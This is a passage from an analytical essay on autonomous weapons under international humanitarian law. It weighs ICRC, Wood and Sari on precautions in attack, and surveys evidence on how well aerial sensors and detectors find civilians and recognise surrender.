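The ICRC could answer that very tight limits can make it unnecessary to check each object. In the empty sea, for example, there may be nothing the weapon could mistake for a submarine. Sari's objection is stronger on land, where a target profile that seems safe in theory may match a civilian vehicle. But he acknowledges near-universal agreement that AI systems cannot yet make the judgements that proportionality requires, which is a technical problem for his own solution. The remaining options are to send the information back to a person, which slows the attack, or to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects possible harm to civilians, which limits its military use.

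In a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac leave open when an attack puts somebody in direct danger. As Sari reports it, they consider three possible moments: when the user activates the weapon and it starts comparing sensor data with its profiles, when it identifies a potential target, and when it selects that target for force. They add that if the test is which act sets events in motion, activation is probably the moment most like laying a mine. They also leave open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid and whether the user has to keep it up to date.

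How long an assessment stays valid depends on the kind of knowledge it uses. An observation that a spot is empty goes out of date within minutes, as the earlier illustration of walkers showed, but knowledge of how many people usually cross the district lasts much longer. An assessment that depends on an empty road should therefore expire much sooner than one that depends on the nearest village being thirty kilometres away.

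The choice of starting point also affects how much time there is to cancel. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects its target, and a Harpy dives as soon as it confirms a radar, the duty to cancel would by itself cover only the dive, which leaves very little time to act. Other duties provide much of the missing protection before then. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians during all military operations, and Sari argues that the duty to verify continues from planning until the engagement starts. Still, the ICRC's early starting point gives the clearest reason to call off a search before the weapon has found anything.

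Jonathan Kwik, in a book Sari cites, attributes much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful to these different definitions of an attack. He thinks the law would essentially rule the weapons out under the narrowest definition, which counts every firing as a separate attack. A proportionality assessment made at launch can cover less of what happens the longer a weapon searches. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari also cites, thinks planners can settle proportionality in advance only for planned missions with weapons that don't loiter.

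### Users who cannot see the area

Suppose a user sends a munition over a hill and has no view of the other side. Families walk up to the target, but no one on the attacking side finds out. On a narrow reading, Article 57(2)(b) does not apply, because the families' presence never became apparent to anyone who could cancel the attack.

Several other duties make it harder for armies to avoid the duty to cancel or suspend an attack by choosing not to look for civilians. The ICRC says that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough. The committee that examined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, cited by Sari, concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A commander who leaves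 a spare drone on the ground could therefore breach these duties even without learning that civilians were present.

The ICRC also says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a supervised weapon could have done the same job and let a person stop the strike, the law "may require" the attacker to use it. The law may also require a slower weapon if the chosen one strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and the slower one would have let a person protect civilians. The attacker is then at fault for launching the attack, even though nobody could have cancelled it afterwards.

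But this only helps if there was a feasible alternative. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that remotely operated aircraft are vulnerable to jamming and cyberattack, and stop working once they lose the link to their operator. They also expect future combat to move too fast for human operators. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, a weapon with a live camera feed may be useless. Wood adds that the law has never required every attacker to see as well as an infantryman. In his view, a method of attack isn't unlawful merely because it makes the status of people on the ground hard to determine.

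Sari and the ICRC both rely on feasibility, but they weigh the military disadvantage of human involvement differently. Other things being equal, Sari would require human involvement wherever people could verify a target more reliably than a machine, but not if the delay would make the attack almost worthless. The ICRC worries that attackers will choose a fast weapon and then use its speed as an excuse for leaving people out. The legal result may depend on whether the mission required speed or only the chosen weapon did.

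A user who cannot see the area may therefore escape the duty to cancel, but still has to justify the launch. An outsider would find that justification hard to check, because the attacker knows how bad the jamming was, which other weapons were ready and how many drones were available, and can usually keep this information secret. A drone video of a crowd gathering before a strike would be much easier for an investigator to assess.

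A weapon's camera might record the families without transmitting the picture, and its software might have no instruction to react to people. If a machine isn't an actor, as Wood argues, nothing has become apparent to anyone. But the designers could have made the weapon send the picture to a person or use it to trigger an abort. On Sari's approach, the planners cannot delegate to the weapon a judgement that it isn't equipped to make. The ICRC holds that built-in safeguards don't satisfy the duty by themselves, although they matter when an attacker chooses between weapons.

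### Forty people beside a radar

In UNIDIR's compendium, Persi Paoli and colleagues offer scenarios that governments can use to test their legal positions, but deliberately draw no legal conclusions. A similar, invented case shows where the interpretations differ.

At six in the morning, an officer activates a munition that will spend two hours searching a rural district for air-defence radars. It detects only radar signals, and a strike will kill anyone within thirty metres. The officer judges that destroying one radar would justify up to five civilian deaths. At ten past seven, forty civilians fleeing shelling stop to rest in a lay-by. A radar parked there switches on, and the munition turns towards it.

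None of the three authorities discusses this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Situation | ICRC | Wood | Sari |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone shows the families and the abort link works | Cancel or suspend | Probably cancel, because the officer can still act on the information | Cancel or suspend |
| No picture and no link; refugees have used the road all week | Do not activate unless the limits keep the weapon away from the road | Weigh the likely harm at launch and consider other weapons | Do not give the weapon a judgement that it cannot make |
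| No picture and no link; nobody could have expected refugees | No failure of foresight, but perhaps the wrong weapon | No breach if the choice of weapon was reasonable | The weapon still could not judge the strike |

When the officer can see the families and stop the munition, the theory of when an attack begins makes little difference. Forty expected deaths are far more than five, the danger is apparent, and cancelling is feasible. If the munition can return to its search pattern, suspending the attack may be enough.

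A working abort link is useful even when no one can see the lay-by. If headquarters receives a report from another unit at seven o'clock that refugees are on the road, that report is information reasonably available to the attacker. The officer should then at least suspend the search near the road, if the weapon allows it, until somebody can find out more.

The readings lead to different results when there is no link and the refugees were foreseeable. Suppose the planners estimate a 2 per cent chance that forty people will be next to the radar and a 98 per cent chance that nobody will. The average is 0.8 deaths per strike (2 per cent of forty), which is below the officer's limit of five. If legality depends on the expected result of the launch as a whole, as Wood's approach seems to allow, the officer may go ahead, provided that no less harmful weapon is available. If each strike has to be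 lawful, the average is irrelevant, because a strike kills either forty people or none, and one that kills forty is disproportionate.

The ICRC requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply, which appears to rule out this kind of averaging. It also asks users to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes, but doesn't say how unlikely an event must be before they may ignore it. Planners who have written down a 2 per cent chance of an event can hardly claim that they didn't foresee it. But if even a one-in-a-million chance counted, nobody could fire any weapon. The ICRC would need to set a threshold between the two, and its choice would decide many real cases.

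The risk also accumulates over repeated launches. If the army launches fifty of these munitions over similar districts, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of striking beside forty people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Each launch looks acceptable when judged by its expected deaths, yet the army should expect about forty civilian deaths over the whole campaign, most likely in one or two strikes. If the army could see the families and abort, it would prevent those strikes and fail to destroy perhaps one radar in fifty.

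If nobody could have foreseen the refugees, Sari's argument is the most demanding of the three, although he is also the most willing to let machines make legal assessments. In his view, foresight at launch does not replace a judgement about the actual strike, which this munition could not make. He might still excuse the officer if no better weapon was feasible, because the duty only requires effort. The ICRC and Wood would both look mainly at what the officer could have known and chosen at six o'clock.

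The expected military advantage can also change. Suppose the munition was clearing the way for an air raid. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may assess the value of each radar strike as part of a larger operation against the enemy's air defences, provided that the operation has definite limits. At seven o'clock, headquarters calls off the raid. The radar is still a lawful target, but destroying it now achieves less, and the officer might no longer accept five deaths for it. Even the deaths of two shepherds in the lay-by could then be excessive. Headquarters would know about the cancellation even if it could not see the radar, and it would have to reconsider every munition still in the air.

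## Detecting that people are present

An attacker has no reason to stop a strike for newly arrived civilians unless somebody or something detects them. This stage only involves detecting that someone is there, and telling a shepherd from a sniper is a separate problem. Engineers have worked for years on finding people from the air, mostly to rescue lost hikers, and their best detectors now find most people who stand in the open in good light. The same detectors can miss nearly everybody at night, and they rarely find a person in a brown jacket who is lying still.

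### What each sensor measures

A visible-light camera records the light that people reflect. It needs daylight or lamps, a clear line of sight, and clothing that contrasts with the ground.

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off as infrared radiation, so it works in the dark. A person on cold ground shows up as a bright spot. *A bio-inspired swarm UAV framework integrating thermal sensing and optimization-based coordination*, a design for a group of search drones, assigns the highest probability of a human to readings between 36 and 38 °C. That rule would work badly on a summer afternoon. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on search and rescue (SAR), shows a summer scene with temperatures from 14.5 to 46 °C, in which people blend into their surroundings. Coats and hats are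 also usually cooler than the body underneath. When temperature doesn't distinguish a person from the surroundings, the detector has to rely on shape, and recognizing a shape takes more pixels than detecting a bright spot.

Thermal cameras don't show people behind a wall, because they record the temperature of its outer surface. Ordinary window glass also blocks most of the radiation they detect, so passengers in a closed car can be invisible to a thermal camera even when they are plainly visible from the pavement.

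Radar sends out radio waves and times their echo to measure distance. It also measures the shift in the echo's frequency, which gives an object's speed towards or away from the radar. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is that speed and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a person walking towards the radar at 1.4 metres a second shifts the echo by about 93 hertz. A seated person shifts it by almost nothing, as does the ground once the radar has corrected for its own movement.

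Radar has difficulty picking out people who keep still. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) leaves stationary echoes out of its analysis because they might come from the ground rather than an object. *Reliable Clutter Suppression for Slow-Moving Weak Target Radar Detection* (2025) simulated a weak target 1.4 kilometres away inside a band of unwanted echoes. Its method never detected the target at 0.1 metres a second and detected it at most 40 per cent of the time at 0.2. The target wasn't specifically a person, but a family resting in a lay-by moves at similar speeds. The effect is milder at short range. In *Millimetre-wave Radar for Low-Cost 3D Imaging* (2023), all the algorithms improved by between 2.6 and 14.5 per cent on a measure of accuracy when the person moved faster.

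Some radars can detect people through walls. *Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Micro-Doppler Signature Representation Method* (2024) used one outside a building, 1.5 metres above the ground, with people moving indoors at a range of 1 to 4 metres. Detecting people through walls from a munition hundreds of metres up is a very different task.

| Sensor | What it measures | What hides people from it | What it copes with |
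|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Roofs, leaves, smoke, darkness, clothing that matches the ground | Warm ground |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from warm surfaces | Roofs, walls, window glass, leaves, ground near body temperature | Darkness, thin smoke |
| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | Metal vehicles, most buildings, keeping still | Darkness, smoke |

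A camera with a fixed number of pixels captures less detail when it covers more ground. *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, a wildlife study, describes searching meadows for fawns with a common drone thermal camera of 640 by 512 pixels. From 40 metres up, one image covers about 37 by 29 metres, and each pixel covers a square 5.75 centimetres wide. The study cites a recommended minimum of 3 by 3 pixels for reliably detecting a small object.

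The danger area in the earlier illustration is a circle with a radius of 100 metres. From a height of 40 metres, the camera would need at least 29 images to cover it. To fit the whole circle into one image, the drone would have to climb to about 270 metres. Each pixel would then cover 39 centimetres, and a standing person seen from directly above would fill little more than one pixel. Higher-resolution cameras ease the problem. Büttner and colleagues took some of their pictures with a thermal camera of 2048 by 1536 pixels, but at that resolution it takes only one image every ten seconds. They report that drone cameras are now approaching the same resolution.

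Speed also reduces image detail. A munition flying at 50 metres a second moves half a metre during an exposure of one hundredth of a second, which is enough to blur a person by about the width of their body unless the camera compensates.

### From an image to a score

A detector is a neural network trained on thousands of images in which somebody drew a box around every person. Given a new image, it draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also mistakes more rocks and tree stumps for people.

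A detector's confidence of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the box holds a person only if testing has shown that about 80 of every 100 boxes with that score are correct. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), studies of recent detectors for HIT-UAV, a widely used set of thermal drone images taken from 60 to 130 metres up, measure the detectors' accuracy but not the reliability of their confidence scores.

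To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the human ones. They usually accept a box if the area it shares with the human box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. Two measures follow:

recall = people found / (people found + people missed)

precision = correct boxes / (correct boxes + false alarms)

If the images contain 100 people and the detector draws 80 boxes, 60 of them correct, then its recall (the share of people it finds) is 60 per cent and its precision (the share of boxes that are correct) is 75 per cent. Recall matters more for civilians near a target, because a person the detector misses may be killed, while a false alarm makes the attacker forgo a strike. But an attacker who gets too many false alarms will raise the detector's confidence threshold, and recall will fall.

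Average precision combines precision and recall over every possible confidence threshold. Suppose a test has four people and the detector draws five boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person and still 1 when it finds the second. By the third person it has drawn four boxes, three of them right, so precision is 0.75. It never finds the fourth person, who counts as 0. The average over the four people is about 0.69. This detector misses at least a quarter of the people at any threshold, though a reader could easily take 0.69 as a fairly good score. The common label "mAP50" means average precision with the half-overlap rule, averaged over the types of object if there are several.

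Under the overlap rule, a small error in position can turn the detection of a tiny figure into a miss. If a person fills a box of 10 by 8 pixels and the detector's box is two pixels too low and two too far to the right, the overlap is 43 per cent and the detection counts as a miss, although it would be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a person is there.

### New places and new days

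The most useful tests put a detector somewhere it has never been, since an army can't collect training pictures of every road it may attack. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports a test on 27 October 2024, when drones searched for 78 volunteers spread out over Učka, a mountain in Croatia, for a treasure hunt. In an earlier experiment, the detector had found 95 per cent of people when each pixel covered 2.0 to 2.5 centimetres of ground, and 14 per cent at 6.0 to 6.5 centimetres. During the treasure hunt, at 2.0 to 2.5 centimetres again, it found 68 per cent in one search and 37 per cent in another. But the day was foggy, some of the cameras were different and the people were more scattered than in the earlier images, where about 28 people had mostly kept together on one path.

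*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) examines how such drops go unnoticed. The HIT-UAV images fall into 39 blocks that appear to be separate recording sessions, and all 39 have images in both the published training and test sets. A detector tested this way is partly tested on scenes it has already learned. When Venkat and Anjali assigned each block entirely to either training or testing, their own small detector's recall fell from 33 to 12 per cent at the same target for false alarms. They inferred the sessions from file names and call the comparison exploratory, but a fall that large is reason to check how a published score was obtained.

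They then trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, with the blocks kept apart. It found 54.5 per cent of the people in the thermal images, with about one false alarm every seven images. On HERIDAL, a set of colour photographs from mountain searches, it found 45.1 per cent at locations absent from its training. They had set the threshold at one location to allow one false alarm every two images, but at the new locations the detector produced nearly twice as many. Numberz.ai, a company that builds such systems, paid for the study, but the figures are easier to trust because the study reports that the standard model easily beat the company's own.

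Sending the best candidates to a larger model on the ground raised recall on HERIDAL to 53.7 per cent. The system still produced 0.64 false alarms per image, or about 77 a minute at two images a second, although the same bush can cause many of them.

Detecting people is harder still in thermal images from rescue work. Büttner and colleagues collected 1,988 such images from real operations and exercises with mountain rescuers and police. The images show 2,643 people, typically about 10 pixels tall. The best detector trained on older public datasets reached an average precision of 0.31. Training on nearly 10,000 new images, which they had taken from cable cars, towers and bridges, raised the best score to 0.55. Some of the remaining failures may be boxes that were a few pixels off, but the large gain from the new images shows that detection depends heavily on how closely the training images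 resemble those from the mission.

Ten volunteers searched the same images for ten seconds each, and all did better than the best model. The five with rescue experience did only slightly better than the five without. The volunteers' boxes needed an overlap of just 10 per cent to count, which may have inflated their results relative to the model's if the model had to meet the usual standard. The model took about three milliseconds per image.

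A human operator would struggle to search a whole danger area with that much care. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find a person in each of several thousand aerial photographs. From the response times, they estimated that an operator would need 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres from a height of 30 metres. At that rate, scanning the 100-metre circle would take nearly four minutes. In the earlier model of walkers, a look at the circle lost all its value as evidence after 2 minutes 24 seconds, so the operator's first observations would be out of date before the scan was finished.

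The best-known case of a detector failing in the field is the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker lost in densely wooded mountains in Japan. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, analysed 18,759 images from about three weeks of the search. Venkat and Anjali recount that one of Manzini and Murphy's detectors had found 84 per cent of the people in the HERIDAL dataset. In the real search it produced no useful lead, labelled rocks and branches as people, and missed members of the search team in the pictures. Newer detectors score higher, but Venkat and Anjali report a similar outcome for a dataset that Nathan and colleagues published in 2026. On colour images taken about 300 metres above a forest during a police search, a recent YOLO model failed, and software that looks for anything unusual raised alarms of which fewer than 3.5 per cent were real.

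### People who lie still or shelter under trees

Venkat and Anjali also filmed people from a drone, at a site and with a camera that were not in any detector's training data. From 117 metres up, YOLO11n listed a walker in red, on pale gravel, among its 16 best candidates in up to 92 per cent of images. They then filmed a person in earth-coloured clothes lying in the open, sitting by a tree, or lying half under branches, from heights of 60 metres or more. The best version of YOLO11n listed that person in 0 to 7.5 per cent of images. When the person wore a bright vest, the rate rose to as much as 100 per cent from 90 metres and 95 per cent from 60 metres.

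The clips showed only one or two people, filmed on two afternoons, and several conditions changed at once between clips, so it is unclear how much of the drop in detection came from the clothes and how much from the height or the branches. The result still matters for civilians under fire, because people lie flat when they hear explosions and few of them own a bright vest.

Settings that work at one height can also fail at another. The version that did best on the walker from 117 metres found 3.8 per cent from 9 metres. A munition that circles high and then dives passes through those heights in seconds.

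Partial cover makes people nearly as hard to detect as camouflage does. *NOMAD* (2023) is a set of 42,825 aerial images that records how much of each person's body is visible. Russell Bernal and colleagues tested a detector on these images and found its performance "too poor" beyond 10 metres whenever less than half of the body showed. A person looking out from a doorway or walking behind a parked lorry would often be less than half visible.

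Trees are the most studied obstacle to detecting people, and a method called airborne optical sectioning can find people beneath them. A drone takes many thermal images as it moves over the forest, and software aligns them at ground level and combines them. Leaves are above the ground, so they appear in a different place in each aligned image and blur out, while a warm body on the ground stays in the same place and becomes clearer. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, tested the method on twenty people lying on the ground in a dense broadleaf forest. In later trials by the same group, described by Venkat and Anjali, a drone found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert on its planned routes. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) still ranks the thermal version first, with an average precision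 of 92.2 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for a version that used colour images.

The method is slow. In the first experiment, the drone spent up to ten minutes on a patch of 30 by 30 metres, from a height of 35 metres. In the later trials, it flew at one metre a second over people who kept still. Ten minutes is acceptable when searching for an injured hiker but far too long for a final check before a strike, because people can walk into and out of the patch in less than two minutes.

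Using more drones helps to detect people under dense vegetation. In *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation*, six thermal drones flew together over a dense forest and followed two people who walked side by side at up to 3 kilometres an hour. Precision and recall were both about 92 per cent. The drones detected whatever stood out most in temperature, so a hot day could give a different result, and the test covered only one pair of walkers. Laser scanning was less promising. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) tested a laser scanner on the ground and found that too little light got through the vegetation to detect objects reliably.

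### Darkness, smoke and rain

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how smoke, dust, rain and fading light affect visible-light detectors. They used software to simulate these conditions in pictures from HERIDAL and from SARD, a set of drone images of actors playing lost or injured people. They trained three detectors of different designs on the clear pictures, set each detector's threshold on those pictures, and kept it fixed afterwards, as a crew in flight would have to. The table gives the range of results across the three detectors at the most severe of three levels of degradation.

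| Condition | People found, HERIDAL | People found, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The scores on clear HERIDAL pictures are about 30 percentage points above the 45 per cent that Venkat and Anjali measured. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani used the official test pictures, whereas Venkat and Anjali tested on whole locations left out of training and set the detection threshold to limit false alarms. Someone planning to fly over unfamiliar ground should expect a score closer to 45 per cent.

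The large difference for rain comes from how the researchers scaled the effect to the image size. They warn against attributing the difference to altitude.

All three detectors found no one in simulated low light. The simulation cut the light to about 1/22 of its original level, which the researchers compare to dim dusk rather than night. Because these images were artificial, they also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs came from the VisDrone collection, which covers only the area around Tianjin, China, according to *FlyPose* (2026). The detector had been trained on staged rescue scenes, so the change of setting may explain part of the failure. Nobody ran the same test on daytime photographs of those streets. Extra training on darkened images raised recall in the simulated dusk to as much as 19 per cent, but on the real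 night photographs the detector found 4 people instead of 2.

Both researchers are high-school students and the paper is new, but they have released their code and full results for anyone to check. The zeros in darkness apply to a munition that carries only an ordinary camera, but not to every weapon, because militaries widely use thermal cameras, which work in the dark.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that when conditions got worse, the detectors mostly stopped drawing boxes around people instead of putting the boxes in the wrong place. An image with no boxes could therefore mean either that the road is empty or that the camera can't make out the people on it. Glare was an exception because it also caused false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for one detector on the SARD images.

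### People whom the tests leave out

Recall is the share of labelled people that a detector finds, and people who don't appear in the image can't be labelled. A test therefore leaves out a family indoors instead of counting them as missed. If a detector finds 90 per cent of visible people and half the people in a village are indoors, it finds 45 per cent of the village. Failure to detect civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties at the bombing sites that Khan's newspaper visited, so the tests have a gap where much of the harm occurs.

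The people in these tests are also volunteers or hikers who would like a drone to find them. Civilians in a war have good reason to stay out of sight of any drone, and may travel at night without lights. Fighters use nets, decoys and smoke to defeat the same sensors, and smoke that hides a lorry also hides any civilians next to it. None of the scores above come from tests with an opponent trying to prevent detection, so they are probably closer to the best case than to the average one.

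Most datasets that label only people are for search and rescue, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). Military laboratories work on related problems. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that vehicle detectors get worse when the lighting, road layout or camera angle changes. That agrees with the results for people, but it doesn't test whether a weapon would notice civilians. Such a test would have to use the weapon's own sensor at its own speed and angle of approach, with people inside buildings and cars and somebody on the ground keeping an accurate count.

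### Repeated looks

A munition that circles for several minutes can look at the same place many times, which could make up for a mediocre detector if each look were independent of the others. For example, if the detector found 90 per cent of people at each look, the chance of missing a given person five times in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Independent here means that the cause of one miss has gone by the next look, as when a branch moves or somebody turns round. If one person in ten is under a roof and the detector finds everybody else, it again finds 90 per cent at each look. But after five looks, or five hundred, it has still missed one person in ten, because the roof hides the same people each time.

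Most real cases lie in between. If a share h of people stays hidden throughout, and the detector misses each of the others with probability q per look, the share missed after n looks is

h + (1 − h)qⁿ

In the table below, q varies so that every row starts from the same recall of 90 per cent.

| People hidden throughout | Missed after 1 look | After 2 looks | After 5 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
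| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All of these rows have a recall of 90 per cent on single images, so testing on single images can't distinguish them. A buyer who multiplies the 10 per cent miss rate across several images could misjudge the chance of missing a person in all of them by a factor of ten thousand.

Venkat and Anjali's clips suggest that the bottom rows are the realistic ones for a person who keeps still. Their own small detector had 44 to 64 chances per clip to find the person in earth-coloured clothes, but it listed that person among its 16 best candidates in at most 1 per cent of images. The attempts failed together because the person, the clothes and the background stayed the same. Video at 30 images a second gives a detector 150 chances in five seconds, but the extra chances add little when the images are nearly identical.

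Looking again helps when something has changed since the last look. Russell Bernal and colleagues propose that a drone should fly lower and look again after an uncertain detection, and that software should combine successive images as more of the body comes into view. Airborne optical sectioning similarly changes the viewpoint until the leaves no longer line up. Switching from a colour camera to a thermal one removes the problem of earth-coloured clothes, but none of these methods can detect people under a solid roof.

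Groups are easier to notice than individuals, at least in the open. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 45 per cent, independently, it has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of four. One detection shows that somebody is there, but not how many people there are. The detector will probably miss all four if they are in the same van.

### Estimating presence without seeing anyone

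An image that shows nobody is more likely to be correct in a place where people seldom go. In the earlier illustration, with 5 moving people per square kilometre, there was about a 15 per cent chance that somebody was in the 100-metre circle. If a perfect observer saw nobody there, that chance fell to zero for that moment. With a real detector, some risk remains. The circle contains 0.16 people on average, and YOLO11n found 54.5 per cent of people in thermal images. If a detector with that rate reports nobody, an average of 0.07 people remain unseen, and the chance that somebody is there is still about 7 per cent. With a detector that finds 7.5 per cent of people, the best result for still people in earth-coloured clothes, the chance falls only from 15 to 14 per cent.

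If the district had ten times as many people, somebody would be in the circle 79 per cent of the time. Even if the same thermal detector reported that the circle was empty, there would be an even chance that somebody was in it. The number of people in the district therefore matters as much as the detector, and planners have to get that number from another source.

Population maps are the usual source of information about whether people are present. A census counts people where they live, in many countries only once every ten years, and mapmakers then distribute the totals over small squares using the buildings visible in satellite images. The maps include people indoors, whom no camera can count. But they show where people slept in the year of the census, so they miss a crowd at a market at noon. They are also badly wrong in wartime, when a town may empty in a day and a village on the road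 out may triple in size. An attacker who relied on the map would be too cautious about the town and not cautious enough about the village.

Mobile phone data can give more recent information. A mobile network keeps a rough record of which mast each phone is using, so the network's operator could notice within minutes or hours that far more phones than usual had gathered near a junction. Because the recorded position may be off by a few hundred metres in a city and by kilometres in the country, it can show that a district has filled up but not that the danger area is clear. Totals that a company shares for research or relief work may be days or weeks old by the time anyone uses them.

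A fall in the number of phones on a network is harder to interpret than a rise. Phones might disappear because their owners have fled, or because shelling has cut the power and people are sheltering in cellars. The count also misses small children, who don't carry phones, and can include soldiers, who often do. Drones can also carry equipment that picks up phone signals directly. Russell Bernal and colleagues note that researchers have tried this as a way of finding missing people. Since radio waves get through many walls, it is one of the few methods that might detect somebody indoors, as long as their phone is on. It may also fail where an army jams the phone network to protect itself from drones.

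## Recognising civilians, the wounded and those who surrender

A person detected beside a road could be a rifleman, a farmer carrying a hoe, or a rifleman who surrendered a minute ago. Of these, an attacker may target only the rifleman who is still fighting. To distinguish between them, a weapon has to recognise what people are doing and sometimes why.

### What each protection depends on

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing at a patrol is easy to see, but other kinds of participation look like ordinary life. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to combat units. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He stays protected if he wants the weapons for himself but is a lawful target during the theft if he takes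 them to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft either way.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who are hors de combat. It covers anyone "in the power" of the enemy, which some lawyers read as wider than capture, and it requires surrendering soldiers to express their intention to surrender clearly. Soldiers lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, also counts people left defenceless by shipwreck as hors de combat. The law also protects medics and chaplains in the armed forces.

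A wound alone does not protect a soldier from attack, and one who keeps firing with a shattered leg is still a lawful target. The ICRC describes how a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get treatment. In sensor data, a wounded soldier approaching to surrender could look like an attacker.

| Protected person | What a sensor might record | What it cannot record |
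|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Clothing, carried objects, shots fired | The purpose of an act, membership of an armed group |
| Wounded soldier | Lying still, no weapon in hand | Whether the soldier could still fight |
| Surrendering soldier | Raised hands, a dropped rifle, a white flag | Whether the surrender is genuine |
| Medic | An emblem, a stretcher | Whether the emblem is genuine |

Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so attackers can breach it by failing to notice that someone has that status. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was hors de combat.

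Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about that person's status. In a civil war, fighters may wear ordinary clothes and civilians may carry guns, so Wood concludes that attackers must often hold fire until someone commits a violent act. A machine might hold fire for longer than a frightened soldier would, since it has no life to protect. But software that labels people as either "fighter" or "civilian" normally picks the more likely label, so it would treat someone as a fighter at a probability of 51 per cent. To comply with Article 50(1), its designers would have to require more certainty than that, and governments disagree about how much.

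The presumption in Article 50(1) covers only doubt about whether someone is a civilian. A man in uniform plainly isn't one, so if it is unclear whether he is surrendering, the article doesn't require the attacker to assume that he is.

### Why surrender is hard for a machine

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can distinguish a tank from a lorry. He asks whether it could also recognise that the tank's crew had surrendered. He sees no reason why this should be impossible in principle, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

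Part of the difficulty is perception. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by detecting a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. That rule would also match a soldier who had just laid his rifle at his feet. To avoid attacking him, the weapon would have to detect that he had put the rifle down, left cover and raised his hands.

The meaning of a gesture also depends on context. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. Sparrow argues that because conventions differ between countries and types of unit, recognising surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and to signal this so plainly that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

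Some soldiers commit perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain a military advantage, by pretending to surrender. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could put their hands up when it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. But a weapon that didn't accept raised hands as a surrender would kill people who were really surrendering. Sparrow adds that a weapon probably can't take prisoners. Soldiers who surrendered to one with no troops nearby might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time, so armies could come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

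Wood replies that a surrendering soldier has to express the intention clearly, and that the law doesn't require the attacker to work out secret wishes. The recognised gestures also involve actions that make a soldier less dangerous, such as putting down a weapon. This is a good answer to much of Sparrow's argument about intentions, but the software would still have to follow a person's actions over time. For example, a soldier who waves a white flag but keeps shooting is not protected.

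Sparrow considers three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, and near perfection. If the aim is only to reduce deaths, matching the actual record is enough. Somebody who thinks that each surrendered soldier has a right to protection would ask for at least reasonable effort. Sparrow leaves the choice open and does not quantify the lowest standard, because he gives no figure for how often soldiers fail to recognise surrender.

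### When protection depends on both sides

Umbrello and Wood argue that nobody can tell whether a soldier is out of combat by looking at that soldier alone. They start from the ICRC's commentary on Article 41, under which a defenceless enemy is hors de combat even if they have not laid down their arms.

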